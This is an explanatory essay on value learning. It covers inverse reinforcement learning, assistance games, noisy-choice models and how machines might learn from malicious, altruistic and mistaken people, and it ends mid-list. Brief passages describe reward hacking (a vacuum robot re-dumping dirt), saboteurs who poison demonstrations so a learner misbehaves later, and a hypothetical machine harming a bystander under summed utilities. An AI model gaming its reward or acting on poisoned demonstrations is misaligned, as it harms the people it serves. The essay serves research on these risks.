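# Learning human values from the behaviour of malicious, altruistic and mistaken people

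## Background: learning what people want by watching them

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research in which machines learn what people want, usually from what they do, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. The machines learn from demonstrations, which are records of the situations someone met and what they did in each. Examples include a log of a driver's trip across a city and a morning of kitchen video. The person (or sometimes program) in the record is called the demonstrator.

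Researchers describe these records in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A *state* is how things stand at a given moment, such as the kettle being on and the mug empty. An *action* is something the person or machine can do in that state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much an agent wants it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, or gives each action a probability. Reward functions can be very short. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero for every move until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on the stakes and the kind of win. A good player's policy, by contrast, has to cover every position the board can reach.

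Outside board games, short reward functions tend to go wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up over and over. A designer can test for the situations that come to mind, but the machine will meet others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat even a written reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

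People also know far more about what they want than they can put into words. Russell compares this to the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut", which any English speaker can hear but hardly anyone could write down as an acoustic rule. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to prefer demonstrations. Letting a robot discover good behaviour by trial and error can be slow, costly or dangerous, while a person can often just demonstrate it.

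### Copying, adopting and serving

A machine can use a demonstration in at least three ways, and the choice between them matters most when nobody would want the machine to copy the demonstrator.

A machine can learn by *imitation*, which means learning to take the actions the demonstrator took without inferring why. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, the designer collects pairs of states and actions and adjusts a model, such as a neural network, until its actions differ little from the demonstrator's. Clones are brittle because small errors add up and carry the machine into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow. They also reproduce whatever behaviour is in the record, so a clone of a driver who cuts off cyclists will do the same.

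*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function that best explains the observed actions. Gammelli and colleagues contrast the two methods with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't help it at a junction the expert never passed. An IRL program can infer that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and then plan new routes accordingly. The inference is never certain, because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

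In plain IRL, the machine pursues the reward function it has inferred as its own. Russell objects to this with the example of a household robot that watches its owner make a cup of coffee every morning and correctly infers that the owner wants coffee. If the robot adopts the owner's reward function, it will want coffee too. "We do not want the robot to want coffee!", Russell writes. A useful robot would know that the owner wants the coffee and bring it to them.

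The third option builds this into the machine's goal. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative IRL, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which is the human's reward. The human knows the reward function, at least in the sense of acting on it. The machine starts with only a probability for each reward function the human might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Its aim stays fixed while its estimate of what would fulfil that aim changes, so it learns a fondness for coffee as a fact about its owner, not as a goal of its own.

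Sharing a payoff also changes the human's behaviour. Plain IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who wants the machine to learn has reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot does not know it.

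Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Someone ignoring the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour takes two staples to mean that θ is anywhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it had seen one of each, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50. So the person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now for about 4 later. Over both stages, making only staples is worth 92 × (1 − θ) and the even split is worth 51, so the two are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. Between 41/92 and 51/92, the best demonstration is one of each, which a person acting alone would not choose.

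Assistance games are hard to solve, and for years researchers studied only toy versions. The earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible goals, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses an environment with roughly 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for games played over many rounds. Even with identical interests, the two sides have to develop something like a shared code, because each human action both earns reward and carries information. The methods approach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction.

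### Allowing for mistakes

IRL and assistance games both need an assumption about how people turn wants into choices. The simplest assumption, that people always choose whatever best gets them what they want, is wrong because people make mistakes. Russell points out that in most chess games one player loses, but not on purpose. A machine that assumed perfect play would have to conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

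The usual repair is the *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a justification for the exponential form. Of all the patterns of choice that fit a given average performance, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it assumes nothing beyond that average.

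The model is still the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI system's outputs and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The common version sets β to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

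A small case shows how the inference runs. A robot considers two hypotheses about its owner: that the owner values coffee 2 units above tea, or that the owner is indifferent. It starts at even odds, with β = 1. If the owner prefers coffee, the chance of their picking it is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. If the owner is indifferent, the chance is 0.5. The robot now sees the owner pick coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the coffee-lover hypothesis becomes

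(0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first cup raises the robot's estimate from 50% to about 64%, a second raises it to 76%, and a third to 85%. If the owner had picked tea on the first morning, the estimate would have dropped to 19%, but later choices could easily raise it again.

That last number depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the robot assigns a coffee lover about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking tea on a given morning. A single cup of tea, perhaps made because the coffee tin was behind the flour, therefore lowers the probability that the person is a coffee lover to about 0.01%. When β is set too high, the robot mistakes people's slips for preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

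### Kinds of demonstrator

Random slips are the mildest kind of error, but many human errors follow a pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) models several such patterns: short-sighted people who choose whatever benefits them right now, people whose estimate of the odds depends on how good the outcome would be, people who feel losses more strongly than gains, and people who barely distinguish a large benefit from a small one. These are all *mistaken* demonstrators, because a naive reading of their behaviour gives the wrong idea of what they want.

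How a person feels about others is a separate matter. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow a scale from psychology on which altruism is the weight someone places on other people's welfare relative to their own. Call that weight λ. With two people, what a person acts on is

own reward + λ × the other person's reward

A *self-interested* demonstrator has λ = 0. An *altruistic* one has a positive λ, and at λ = 1 values the other person's welfare as much as their own. A *malicious* one has a negative λ, and so gains from the other's loss. In a larger group, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards.

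Suppose one cup of coffee is left in an office pot. Ana would get 2 units from it and Ben 3. Taking the cup is worth 2 to Ana, and leaving it for Ben is worth 3λ. Ana takes it if she is self-interested or malicious. If she is altruistic, with λ = 1, her best choice is to leave it, but under the noisy-choice model with β = 1 she still takes it about 27% of the time. A robot that sees Ana take the cup therefore can't be sure whether she is altruistic, self-interested or malicious. For this reason, Villin and Dimitrakakis call it "dangerously simplistic" to infer personal rewards directly from actions.

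Cruel and kind people can both make mistakes. Russell lists mistakes and malice among the obvious difficulties of learning values from behaviour, because people are irrational and weak-willed, and some are evil. An assistance game does not by itself remove the difficulty of malice, because a machine whose only payoff is a malicious person's reward is rewarded for harm. Russell's claim that a machine need not copy bad behaviour therefore depends on the machine also giving weight to everyone else.

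### Malice and deception

A malicious demonstrator has goals that include harming others, whether or not they know that a machine is learning from them. A *deceptive* demonstrator acts to make the machine learn the wrong thing. One person can be both, but malice and deception pose different problems.

Computer intruders are a clear case of malice. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) converts the logs left on a compromised machine into a sequence of states and actions (gain access, download a tool, copy out data, delete traces) and applies IRL with the noisy-choice formula. This produces weights on six features of the attacker's style, including impact, duration and evasion. An intruder who mostly wants to stay hidden gets a different profile from one who mostly wants to cause damage, and defenders could use these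 profiles to help identify who was behind an attack. The program learns what attackers want but is not meant to attack anything itself. The intruders are not tailoring their behaviour to the program, although they do delete evidence, which leaves the logs less complete. Shinde and Doshi treat that habit as another preference to infer.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) studies a machine that learns a task from several experts, some of whom deliberately demonstrate it wrongly so that the machine will misbehave later. The saboteur starts from a correct demonstration and can alter the moves at just a few key points, so most of the record looks fine. The test task is a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The saboteur's own preferences about landing don't matter here, and the altered demonstration is by design a poor guide to them. The intruder's logs, in contrast, are fairly good evidence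 of a malicious goal.

People can deceive a robot without wishing anyone harm. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that takes one demonstration from each of several people and combines them into a single reward function for its later work. Each person then weighs the immediate reward of acting naturally against the later benefit of influencing the robot in their favour. An office worker who only slightly prefers coffee to tea might drink a lot of coffee in front of the robot. The person making paperclips and staples also chose an action for its effect on the robot, but that action made the robot's estimate more accurate, while the coffee drinker's makes it less accurate.

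Much of the literature uses "adversarial" for both people who sabotage the learner and people who are malicious. Dasgupta uses it for saboteurs, while Villin and Dimitrakakis use it for anyone with a negative λ, including people who don't know that a machine is watching. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, points out that most IRL research assumes that demonstrators, however imperfect, are "acting in good faith". The thesis lists both "adversarial demonstrations" and "malicious demonstrators" as keywords, though its subject is attacks on the learner.

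## The argument that a machine can learn from bad people without becoming bad

In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) argues that a robot can learn from bad behaviour without copying it, as long as its designers follow three principles. He is responding to a worry he raises on behalf of his listeners, that a machine that learns from people who cheat, bully and steal will do the same. Some listeners may raid the fridge at night, for example, and would not want a robot to pick up the habit.

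Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the principles as they are worded in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Assistance games express these principles mathematically.

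### From a bad act to a harmless plan

A machine built this way has no goals of its own for bad people to corrupt. It can learn what a thief wants without wanting it too, just as it can learn that its owner wants coffee without wanting coffee itself. The theft is only evidence of what the thief wants, and there is usually more than one way to get that. The machine also has to consider people other than the thief. Russell writes that it "has to respect the preferences of everybody", which includes the people who get robbed.

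Russell's example is a passport official who takes bribes because he needs to feed his family and send his children to school. A behavioural clone of him would also take bribes, but Russell's robot works out why he takes them and helps him send the children to school. Suppose, for illustration, that the schooling is worth 10 units to the family and the bribes cost the applicants 15. Bribery then has a net value of −5. If the robot can find a scholarship that costs other people only 3, the official still gets the schooling and the net value is +7.

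The example favours the argument. A man who takes bribes may be a poor father, but he may also like expensive watches or enjoy seeing applicants beg, and the robot would need more than a record of bribes to tell which. There may also be no scholarship available. Still, the argument holds up well where the harm is only a means, because a machine that knows what someone is trying to achieve can look for another way to achieve it, which a machine that copies actions can't do.

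When a person's goal is the harm itself, the machine can't find a harmless way to achieve it. Suppose the official has plenty of money and turns people away because he enjoys their distress. Every plan that gives him what he wants includes somebody's distress. The machine could offer him a cruel film instead, but if the film satisfied him, then he wanted a thrill and the distress was only a means to it. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, argues that some people have "a genuine preference for there to be more suffering", at least under some conditions. Understanding such people's motives doesn't help the machine find a harmless alternative, so the outcome depends on how it weighs their preferences against everyone else's.

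One option is to give each person a machine that serves only its owner, so that no machine has to weigh one person's interests against another's. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects this because such machines would give an advantage to people who care less about others. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later, a plan that would not be open to a machine whose owner cared about Ivan. Laws might forbid the worst of this behaviour, but Russell expects very capable machines to find loopholes. Shah is less sure, because once everybody has such a machine, the ordinary ways in which people penalise each other for breaking norms might scale up too. That would depend on whether AI does more to help people break norms or to help others catch them.

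A perfectly impartial machine has a different drawback. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* gives the example of Harriet, who comes home hungry, and her robot Robbie, who tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Harriet might be proud of Robbie, but hardly anyone would buy such a robot. Russell has not settled on a compromise between the two. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he was still asking in February 2025 whether AI systems should attend to the preferences of the designer, the user, everybody, or some weighted combination.

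### Adding up Ann and Bob

The usual starting point for weighing people's preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out how AI researchers use it. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, meaning a number for each outcome that says how much the person wants it. Suppose that the machine's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that everyone agrees on how likely the various outcomes are. Finally, suppose that whenever every person prefers one outcome to another, the machine does too. The machine's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

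U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, reasoning that a fair judge should choose as if they were equally likely to be any of the people involved.

This looks like a guarantee that everyone counts equally, but it isn't one once people care about each other. Take Ann and Bob. Bob cares only about his own welfare. Ann cares about her own welfare plus λ times Bob's, where λ is her altruism level. A machine that adds their utilities with equal weights maximises

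(Ann's welfare + λ × Bob's welfare) + Bob's welfare = Ann's welfare + (1 + λ) × Bob's welfare

If Ann is fond of Bob and λ = 0.5, Bob's welfare gets a weight of 1.5 and Ann's a weight of 1. If she mildly dislikes him and λ = −0.5, his weight falls to 0.5. If she hates him and λ = −1.5, his weight is −0.5, so the machine's total rises when Bob's welfare falls. Suppose the machine can either mend Bob's roof or wreck his garden. Mending the roof gives Bob 4 and takes 6 from Ann, for a total of −2. Wrecking the garden takes 4 from Bob and gives Ann 6, for a total of +2. The machine therefore wrecks the garden, although nobody built any malice into it.

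Hatred as strong as Ann's may be rare, but mild dislike adds up. If Bob puts a weight of 1 on his own welfare and eleven other people each put a weight of −0.1 on it, the total is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. None of the eleven would give up much to hurt him, and neither would a machine serving all twelve, but the machine's objective is now higher when Bob is worse off. The old fear that majorities will mistreat unpopular minorities therefore applies even when nobody is a sadist.

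If Bob hates Ann as much as she hates him and both lose 2 units of welfare, Ann's utility changes by −2 + 1.5 × 2 = +1, and so does Bob's. Both therefore prefer the outcome in which both are worse off, and Harsanyi's condition about unanimous preferences requires the machine to choose that outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem most naturally applies to what they call welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare. When the sum includes other preferences, such as Ann's and Bob's wish to see each other harmed, maximising it can leave both of them worse off.

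### Ways to discard ill will

Russell accepts that a robot learning from people needs to filter out values incompatible with the general welfare. He tentatively suggests a test modelled on Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A reward function that gives little or negative value to other people's well-being fails the test, because if everyone had one like it, nobody would get much reward. The test is attractive because it depends on the form of a reward function rather than on any particular culture's moral rules.

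However, the test can reject acceptable values and accept malicious ones. Because it rejects people who give *little* value to others, it rules out ordinary self-interest along with cruelty, even though self-interested people can do well by trading with each other. It can also accept hatred of a small group. If everyone wished left-handed people ill, about nine people in ten would get on fine. And as the last example showed, Ann and Bob both gain utility from their shared ruin, so a world of strong haters can produce a lot of reward. The test rejects them only if it measures welfare with the ill will already removed, but it was supposed to justify removing the ill will in the first place.

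In slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes a blunter remedy, which is to "zero out negative-altruism preferences" such as sadism, pride and envy. In the calculation above, the machine replaces any negative λ with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ann's −1.5 becomes 0, and Bob's weight goes back up to 1. Ann's own welfare still counts in full.

Much then depends on what counts as "her own welfare". If Bob's suffering gives Ann real pleasure, the machine could record that pleasure as part of her welfare and never infer a negative λ. It would then keep hurting Bob for her sake. To work, the rule has to exclude both preferences for harm and pleasures that come from it, and there must be a reason to treat those pleasures differently from others.

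Harsanyi had given a reason for excluding malicious preferences in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, which Russell cites on the problem of evil individuals. Harsanyi argues that people care about satisfying each other's preferences out of goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards Ann can oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob. Ann remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of her personality has no claim to be considered, so her pleasure in Bob's pain doesn't count either. Harsanyi treats mistakes separately from malice. He first asks what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and then excludes any antisocial preferences that remain.

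A strict utilitarian might answer that pleasure counts equally whatever its source, and that victims nearly always lose more than their tormentors gain. The example of the eleven people who mildly dislike Bob shows why a designer shouldn't rely on that balance. A more serious difficulty for Harsanyi is deciding what counts as antisocial. He lists sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which have less in common than they seem to. BBC Science Focus quotes the list and leaves open whether machines should ignore everything on it.

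In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between personal preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities someone wants for themselves, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences, even kind ones, violates the principle that each person counts equally. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own.

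Applied to Ann and Bob, excluding external preferences sets λ to 0 whatever its sign. The weight on Bob's welfare under each rule is as follows:

| Ann's attitude to Bob | Plain sum | Ill will set to zero | All external preferences excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fond of him (λ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Indifferent (λ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mild dislike (λ = −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hatred (λ = −1.5) | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

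Harsanyi's 1977 rule gives the same numbers as the third column, but it has a different justification and treats pleasure from harm differently.

Russell's definitions of preference fall on both sides of Dworkin's line. In the 2017 talk, he defines a person's values as whatever they would prefer "their life to be like", which seems to leave Bob's life out of Ann's values. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines preferences over complete futures, which include Bob's life.

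### Altruists, envy and punishment

The rules disagree about altruists in the top row of the table. Under the plain sum, and also when the machine removes only ill will, Bob's weight rises from 1 to 1.5 because Ann is fond of him. With ten such friends his weight would be 6, while a man with no friends would still have 1. If affection is mutual, with λ = 0.5 on both sides, Ann and Bob each count for 1.5. If each cares about the other's *utility*, so that Ann also enjoys Bob's pleasure at her good fortune and vice versa, each counts for 2. A machine that used these weights to hand out scarce medicine would favour popular people, which is hard to defend as impartial benevolence.

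Dworkin's rule fixes this, but it also ignores altruistic preferences. If a mother cares more about her daughter's health than her own, the machine gives no weight to what she wants most. The rule's defenders can reply that the daughter's health already counts as part of the daughter's welfare, and that the mother's grief if the girl falls ill counts as part of her own. This answers most of the objection, but it leaves out the mother's wish for her daughter to do well after the mother dies, when she will feel no grief.

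The rule also disadvantages anyone whose interests count with the machine only because other people care about them. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book with a comment thread, includes the objection that a machine devoted to human preferences has no reason to count animals. Russell's machine does have one reason, since many people care about animals, but their concern is an external preference. If a designer excludes external preferences and doesn't give animals weight directly, the machine has no reason left to count them.

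Envy is harder to classify than the lists suggest. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter from an economics textbook, groups spite and envy as cases where benefits to others may reduce a person's utility. It lists inequality aversion, a preference for more equal outcomes, separately. Someone who objects to a colleague's bonus might be envious or averse to inequality. If the colleague does the same job for twice the pay, the objection seems more like a complaint about fairness than ill will, but a machine that zeroes every negative λ would discard it. The two motives differ when the positions are reversed, since a person who dislikes inequality should also object to their own unearned bonus. Excluding all external preferences discards the complaint whether it comes from envy or inequality aversion, except for the part about the person's own low pay.

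The wish to see wrongdoers punished is the hardest case. Someone who wants their attacker to go to prison wants something bad to happen to another person, which looks like a negative λ towards that one person. Buhler's definition of sadism, with its "at least under some conditions", is broad enough to include a person who wants only the guilty to suffer. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which people often feel when someone has wronged them. Under all three exclusions, the machine would give no weight to the victim's desire for retribution. It could still support prisons, because future victims have an interest in not being attacked and prisons may prevent some attacks. But if the attacker were now old and harmless, the machine would have no reason to support a sentence, and many people would think it had missed something. The desire does pass the Kant-like test, though, because if everyone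 wanted wrongdoers to suffer, there might be less wrongdoing and most people would do well.

Reducing spite also raises a practical worry, because people who are known to retaliate are risky to cheat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* includes a low-cost proposal to filter out human feedback that could make an AI system spiteful, but acknowledges that less spiteful systems may be easier for others to exploit. The organisation, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, doesn't currently think this makes reducing spite a bad idea overall.

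### The filter does not come from watching people

The machine did not learn any of these rules from its demonstrators. By watching Ann, it can learn how much she wants to hurt Bob, but however long it watches, it cannot learn that it should ignore that desire. A designer who tells it to do so has written in a value by hand, which value learning was meant to avoid as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences consistently but does not cover which preferences are acceptable. Russell also recognises the problem, asking whether it is possible to keep robots from being corrupted "without imposing preemptive (and hence culturally relative) constraints" on the values that designers allow.

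The objection applies to more than the filter. Ann's behaviour doesn't show that Bob should count, that the two should count equally, or that people should count and cats shouldn't. Russell's machine is benevolent towards everyone because its designers decided all this at the start, by adopting his first principle.

The best reply is that a machine can learn from more than Ann's treatment of Bob. Other people see what she does and object. Russell points out in the TED talk that most of what people write is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it", and a machine could read all of it. In *If We Succeed*, he counts commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence about human preferences, along with choices and inaction. In the passport office, this evidence would include the official's bribes, the law against them, the applicants' complaints,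 and his habit of taking the money in a plain envelope when nobody is looking. He may also wish he were not the kind of man who does this, which would be a preference about his own preferences. A machine that learned from all this would know a lot about what people think a passport official should and shouldn't do, without anyone having to write it down for the machine.

This is a good reply to the charge that the machine would have no idea which behaviour is bad, but it is less clear that it can also supply the filter. Most disapproval is a preference about how other people live, so a machine that followed Dworkin would have to throw out the evidence against cruelty along with the cruelty. A machine that kept the evidence would need to know which disapproval to trust. People have strongly disapproved of interracial marriage, and legislatures have written that disapproval into law. Zhi-Xuan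 and colleagues warn that many social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. The written record is also lopsided. Russell says, in answer to a question after the talk, that books mostly describe what kings, princes and elite white men did.

Preferences about preferences don't settle the question either. Siding with the higher-level wish seems right for a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, but wrong for a gay man who has grown up ashamed of his desires and wants to be rid of them. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* argues that once preferences have several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. Ann's higher-level wishes may also be no kinder than her lower-level ones, since she may have thought it over and concluded that Bob deserves what he gets.

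One commenter on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* tries to avoid this problem by appealing to what people would prefer if they were smarter, better informed and more self-controlled. On this view, the aim is to give all beings a good life, rather than an equal say regardless of how sadistic they are, and working out what a good life involves has to start from facts about human brains. Another commenter objects that people don't hold these idealised preferences, so calling them human values is misleading. Idealising also requires choosing which changes count as improvements, and better information alone might not make Ann kinder.

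So the reply reduces what designers have to put in by hand but doesn't eliminate it. They may not need a list of forbidden wishes, because a machine could learn most of that list from how people talk about and respond to each other's conduct. They still need a rule for whose objections count and how much, because the machine can't learn that rule from the objections without first deciding which ones to listen to. Russell's argument shows that a machine can learn from bad people without adopting their conduct, but it relies on a moral premise about everybody else to keep the machine from serving those people's worst wishes.

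### Roles and agreements as an alternative

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right filter starts from a mistake. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters and should not be the target. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. For example, a driving system should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do.

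In this scheme, Ann's assistant doesn't need to calculate her λ. It helps her with her own projects but refuses to hurt Bob, because good assistants don't harm bystanders for their clients. If she is angry, it might try to talk her out of it. It can decline to wreck his garden without knowing whether she is a sadist, a jealous neighbour or a woman with a legitimate grievance. It also doesn't leave her to help people in Somalia, because its role allows it to favour the person it works for within limits that protect everyone else.

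Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF is already closer to teaching a standard than its talk of preferences suggests. Developers usually ask raters which of a language model's answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters are applying a standard, and the data help the system learn an approximation of it. Treating their answers as personal preferences can give bad results. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, most users say that they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That shows what they would enjoy, but if the question was what the model should do, the developers might instead give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, averaging their judgements will teach the system to ignore it, so it may be better to give more weight to the people the insult targets.

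They also argue on political grounds that the companies that could realistically build a machine to optimise everyone's preferences impartially have no incentive to do so, and that such a machine would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Limits on what assistants may do to third parties require less benevolence, and people who could never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may still agree on those limits.

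Learning from behaviour is still useful, because an assistant has to work out what its user wants. It could help the passport official much as Russell's robot does, but the limits on its help come from the role rather than from a sum of everyone's inferred utilities.

The problem of bad people returns when someone has to set the standards for an AI's role. Slaveholders had detailed and widely accepted standards for overseers, and an AI overseer that followed them would have been well aligned with its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know that existing norms can be unjust, so they want standards to come from fair negotiation. But if Ann has more power than Bob, she can bargain for a standard that lets her assistant mistreat him, and if she hates him enough, she may prefer no agreement to a decent one. Their answer draws on contractualism, the view that moral rules should be ones nobody could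 reasonably reject. Bob could reasonably reject a rule that lets Ann's assistant hurt him, but Ann will reject a rule that forbids it, so the scheme works only if her rejection doesn't count as reasonable. That requires a judgement about which of her wishes should count, much like the one Harsanyi made.

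## Mathematical results: what mistaken choices can reveal

Before a machine can decide how much weight to give Ann's wishes, it has to find out what they are. Human error makes this harder, but some of the difficulty would remain even if people never made mistakes.

### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

In the simplest form of reward ambiguity, different rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone puts the kettle on every morning and then makes coffee. A program could explain this with a reward of 10 for getting coffee and 0 for everything else. A reward of 20 for coffee would also explain it, because doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best. So would a reward of 0 for everything, including coffee, because every policy would then be equally good.

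*Potential shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The person gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it. If they leave one step later, the loss is worth γΦ at the time of entry, so the gain and loss cancel. Over a whole plan, only −Φ for the starting state remains, and this is the same for every plan.

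In the kitchen example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 20 while the kettle is on and 0 otherwise. The reward for putting the kettle on becomes 18, the reward for getting the coffee becomes 10 − 20 = −10, and each extra step with the kettle on has a reward of −2. The coffee plan was worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is now worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9. Boiling the kettle forever was worth 0 and is now worth 18 − 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. The old and new reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, even though the new one seems to describe someone who loves boiling water and dislikes coffee.

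Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. As an example of the last change, if a bus is late half the time, a passenger who gets a reward of 10 when it is punctual and 0 when it is late will behave just like a passenger whose rewards are the other way round.

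These differences do no harm while the machine works in the same kitchen with the same discount rate, because the ranking of plans is the same. They can matter when either changes. If the owner buys a device that fills an empty mug in one step, the old record puts no limit on the reward for that step, because the step wasn't possible when the record was made. Watching a perfect demonstrator in a wide enough range of environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

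A perfect demonstrator also reveals only their first choice. Someone who always drinks coffee might like tea nearly as much or hate it. If someone instead picks coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and water 10%, then under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the differences in value are the logarithms of the ratios between these percentages. Coffee is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than tea, and tea ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than water. With enough data, a program that has the right model of how a person's mistakes depend on what they want can recover their ranking of every policy, which it can't do for a person who never errs.

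### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what happens without that knowledge. They call whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour a *planner*. Formally, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. All of the person's skill, bias and confusion is in p. The program is given only π and has to split it into a p and an R. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the program has the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

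Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores R and always returns π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of wants. Further observation can't help, because the program already has the whole policy.

Acting on a guess can be costly. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of a policy, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result under R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which holds for any policy π the machine might choose:

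max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever the machine does, it cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the usual defence against cheats is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. On this measure, three silly explanations are among the simplest:

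- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed habit. The reward function is 0 everywhere, and the planner always returns π.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action that π picks in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward function is −R_π, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

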